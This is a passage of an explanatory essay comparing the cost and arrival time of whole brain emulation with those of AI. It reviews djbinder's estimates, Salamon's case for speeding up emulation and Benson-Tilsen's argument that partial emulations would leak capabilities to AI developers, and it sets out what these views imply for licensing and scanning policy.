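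*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an assessment by the LessWrong user djbinder, puts human-level AI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. On that timeline, AI would almost certainly arrive before brain emulation. djbinder wrote the assessment with a good deal of help from the AI model Claude and describes it as rough in many places. It is also the source of the estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to come from something other than brain emulation.

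AI is already far ahead of brain emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a worm completely, but in December 2026, AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a good engineer a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. AI has also solved open problems in mathematics.

Money explains part of the difference. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while djbinder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that more than 5,000 people contribute to emulation, even counting those in neighbouring fields. Emulation is also slower to improve because much of the work involves handling tissue. Schons doubts that AI will speed it up as much as enthusiasts expect, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of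 them limited by the speed of the chemistry.

Only a very long halt to AI would restore the order Hanson assumed, in which emulation arrives before AI. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be far too short.

### What an emulation could earn

Hanson's contract lawyer keeps copying herself until her wage falls to c + m, her running cost plus whatever else she requires. If an AI system can do the same work at a price a, no employer will pay her more than a. Even the first copy is then worth making only if

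c + m ≤ a

On current figures, c alone is far above a. djbinder gives the example of a 2,000-word memo, which takes a language model about 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) at $10 to $30 per million. A person might need three hours to write it.

| Who writes the memo | Cost |
|---|---|
| A language model | 3 to 9 cents |
| A senior professional at $200 an hour | $600 |
| An emulation on 20,000 chips, at human speed | $120,000 |
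| The same emulation at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| An emulation compressed a thousandfold, at human speed | $120 |

The first row understates the language model's cost, because models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. Even with a hundred times as many tokens, the memo would cost no more than $9. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred chips each.

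Cheaper chips would lower the price of both emulations and AI labour, so they would not close the gap between them. Emulations could catch up only if engineers found much more efficient ways to run them. Cheaper chips could still eventually make emulations competitive with human professionals, whose wages don't fall when hardware gets cheaper.

Compressing the emulation a thousandfold would make it cheaper than the human professional, but still more than a thousand times as expensive as the language model. Engineers might attempt this compression by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this method could reproduce a person's behaviour over the next few seconds, but doubts that it could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. Collecting the training data might also mean running the emulated person through years of experience, which would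 raise many of Bradley and Saad's objections to the treatment of Emma.

The assessment concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. The brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of its activity is unrelated to tasks like writing memos. This is a forecast about machines nobody has built, but the predicted gap is so wide that a hundredfold error would not change the conclusion.

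If emulations can't earn enough to pay for their hardware, the selection that Hanson described hardly begins, because nobody will lend money to make copies. The hardware overhang also matters less. Chips would be plentiful, but anyone who wanted to run a million emulations would have to outbid the AI companies already using them.

Other motives for copying would remain. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that people pursue emulation partly for its labour and partly to go on living. Someone who wants to outlive her body needs only one running copy, perhaps with backups, and an investor made rich by AI could pay for that. A politician might still want a million loyal voters, and a dictator might want police who never develop doubts. A cap on emulated workers would protect few human jobs if AI had already taken them, so rules on copying would be less about wages and more about votes and force.

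The economic pressure could return if a government restricted AI labour but not emulations. If it barred AI systems from practising law, for example, the price a would no longer limit what an emulated lawyer could charge. She would compete only with humans, and cheaper hardware would again make her worth copying.

### Emulation within a year or so of advanced AI

Once AI can do the science, the remaining delays are mostly physical. djbinder estimates how long they would last if a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) ran the project with plenty of money.

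| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and the project needs two to four batches |
| Scan, emulate and check a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Mistakes may appear only in the mouse's behaviour, and correcting each takes weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

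Each step mostly has to wait for the one before, so the total is between seven and twenty months. The assessment estimates about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but says it could easily take more than a year. Its summary is more cautious, calling a timeline of several years after AGI achievable but one of several months unlikely.

The faster schedules require a lot of equipment. A three-month human scan needs about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan, and somebody would have to build nearly all of them while the neuron experiments were running.

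There are good reasons to expect delays. If the scan misses an important molecule, the team can't repeat the scan, because the brain no longer exists. A careful team might therefore test the process on monkeys before risking a person. Small errors in the emulation's learning rules could also change who the person is. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a single change in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal for a week and then slowly become somebody else, so two weeks of testing wouldn't reveal much about its long-term development.

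Even so, this schedule would leave little time for legislators who wait for a warning. With AI's help, the first human emulation could follow an emulated mouse by two to four months, which is less time than the European Union needed just to change the dates in its AI Act. A licensing law for human scans would therefore have to be in force before AI could do the neuroscience. Inspectors would have an easier search, though, because 64,000 microscopes are harder to hide than 16,000.

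### The case for speeding emulation up

Some people would welcome the fast arrival of emulations because they think emulations could help make AI safe. An emulation starts with a human's goals, whereas nobody can be sure what goals a newly designed AI will have. In her talk, Salamon argues that this makes emulations a relatively known quantity, so people could prepare safety measures for them in advance. Emulated researchers might also find AI easier to supervise, because faster chips would speed up both the AI and any emulations running on the same chips, so the AI would seem no faster to them. Minds that might live for centuries could also take long-term dangers more seriously.

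She does not expect emulation to replace AI for good. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than humans can, so a world of emulations would either build AI or somehow stop the research permanently. She also raises the possibility of using a partly controlled AI to create emulations, who would then help build a better AI.

Delaying only emulation would sacrifice these benefits while AI continued to advance. The size of the loss would depend on which technology would have arrived first without the delay. If emulation could have come first, the delay might lose decades of help from emulated safety researchers. If AI was going to come first anyway, the delay would lose only what emulations could have done afterwards, probably during a pause in AI development.

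According to Foresight Institute's report on the workshop, the strategy makes sense only if AI is not too close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and that effort would not create other serious risks or ethical problems. The first condition looks doubtful as of December 2026. The second is doubtful too. djbinder points out that such a small field could not quickly absorb a billion dollars, and expects basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

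The same assessment questions whether emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI. Laboratories can see much more of what happens inside a language model than anyone can see inside a human, and they put great effort into training and testing it. An emulated person would wake up as a file in a data centre, a situation no human has ever faced. If ordinary drugs can change someone's personality, a large increase in intelligence could change it much more. These doubts are reasonable, but seeing inside a model helps only as far as people understand what they see, and methods for finding out what an AI wants are still imperfect.

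### The objection that AI developers would benefit first

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose Effective Altruism Forum post calls emulation research net harmful, agrees that a complete human emulation would be very valuable. He thinks an emulated person might improve their own intelligence and prevent an AI catastrophe, and that this would probably justify the risk. He objects to what researchers would have to produce before they could make one.

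His argument starts from the variety of things a faithful emulation must get right, from electrical signals that last milliseconds to changes in gene activity that last days. Some are much harder to measure than others, so researchers will master them one at a time. Long before anyone can emulate a whole person, laboratories will have partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or a working piece of cortex (the brain's outer layer).

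He then argues that these parts would be powerful, because whatever makes a finished emulation clever has to be in the computer before the emulation is finished. AI developers could take the working parts and use machine learning to supply the rest. The result would be more capable but less human, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it think as a human does. He thinks secrecy would not prevent this, because the project is too large and would last too long to keep its methods from spreading. He concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would make things worse, and that most projects would end in that range.

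A project might try to avoid the danger by modelling only fast electrical signals and leaving out learning. Benson-Tilsen replies that the result might resemble a person for thirty seconds but not for ten hours, which would make it about as useful as a language model.

The history of AI gives his argument little support, since most of the recent advances did not draw on neuroscience. He accepts this, and explains that neuroscience has not yet progressed far enough to contribute much. That explanation is plausible but hard to test before the harm has happened.

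In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that a project to build human emulations would probably do harm, but defended mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of studies have already examined, so a complete map would add little that AI developers could use. Human drives such as compassion and loneliness come from a few thousand distinct groups of cells elsewhere in the brain. Neuroscientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing 3,000 would take three centuries. A map would show which groups to study first, and the results might help people give AI better motives. Benson-Tilsen was unsure about maps on their own, but did not trust anyone to pick out the harmless projects, because funders have supported AI safety research that ended up making AI more capable.

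Another commenter thought the leak hardly mattered, because AI companies were making their systems more capable without help from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan assumes an emulation could do something important that AI cannot. If so, researchers must put that ability into a computer before they finish the emulation, and AI developers could take it. This is a good answer to people who value emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to people who value them for their motives, since an emulation no cleverer than existing AI might still be worth having if people could trust her.

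djbinder tries to measure the leak. The estimate for a $100 million investment in emulation research multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, put at 3 percent, by the investment's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, put at 7 percent:

365 days × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days

$100 million would bring AI forward by about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 percent is a judgement based on past breakthroughs and current budgets. If there were a 20 percent chance each decade of a discovery that brought AI forward by five years, it would rise to 10 percent, and the estimate would rise to about two and a half days. That average includes a small chance of a very large jump, which is what Benson-Tilsen fears. The estimate also covers only a modest investment. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks.

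In her talk, Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. She thought extra money would do little for hardware but could speed up brain imaging and especially the modelling of neurons. All three also help brain-like AI, and she did not know which technology would gain more. On djbinder's figures, $100 million would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by about nine days, compared with one day for AI. Emulation would gain more, but far too little to come first.

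Those nine days would matter only if governments had halted AI development and the halt was about to collapse. If the halt has a chance h of ending each month and emulation takes T months to build, arriving Δ months sooner helps with a probability of about

h · Δ · e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is never more than 0.9 percent. The assessment assumes 0.3 percent, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It also assumes a 1 percent chance that both emulations would be useful and governments would agree to a halt. If having emulations in time then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million. The inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a grant of this size would do little good or harm. The dispute matters much more for a programme costing tens of billions.

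### What the three views imply for policy

Anyone who shares Salamon's hopes should oppose a delay in scanning and pay for faster scanning and modelling. Benson-Tilsen's argument supports delay, but it applies more to research on how neurons learn than to microscopes. It therefore conflicts with the advice to fund research on how synapses change so that emulations arrive while they are still expensive. That advice is less compelling if AI comes first, because employers would have little reason to copy emulations even when chips were cheap. In djbinder's view, slowing scanning now would gain very little time, because advanced AI could make up the lost work in months. A ban on scanning human brains after AGI arrives would gain much more.

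The three views also support different kinds of licence. Salamon's argument favours a small, well-guarded project that can start quickly with volunteers whom people trust. For Benson-Tilsen, a licence that applies only to human emulations comes too late, because AI developers could already have learned what they needed from a mouse. His argument supports licensing animal and partial emulations too, and weighs against requiring projects to publish their code. If djbinder is right about the schedule, it matters most that a licence already exists when AI begins to run laboratories.

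Staged release could still serve Salamon's purpose if the first emulations worked on AI safety before they took ordinary jobs. It would do nothing about the harm Benson-Tilsen describes, which happens before there is a human emulation to release. If emulations cost far more than AI, few employers would want the places each stage opened, and the stage that admits emulations to selected trades could be dropped. The statute on legal status would still be needed, because people who become emulations to survive will need to own property and sign contracts even if nobody wants to hire them.
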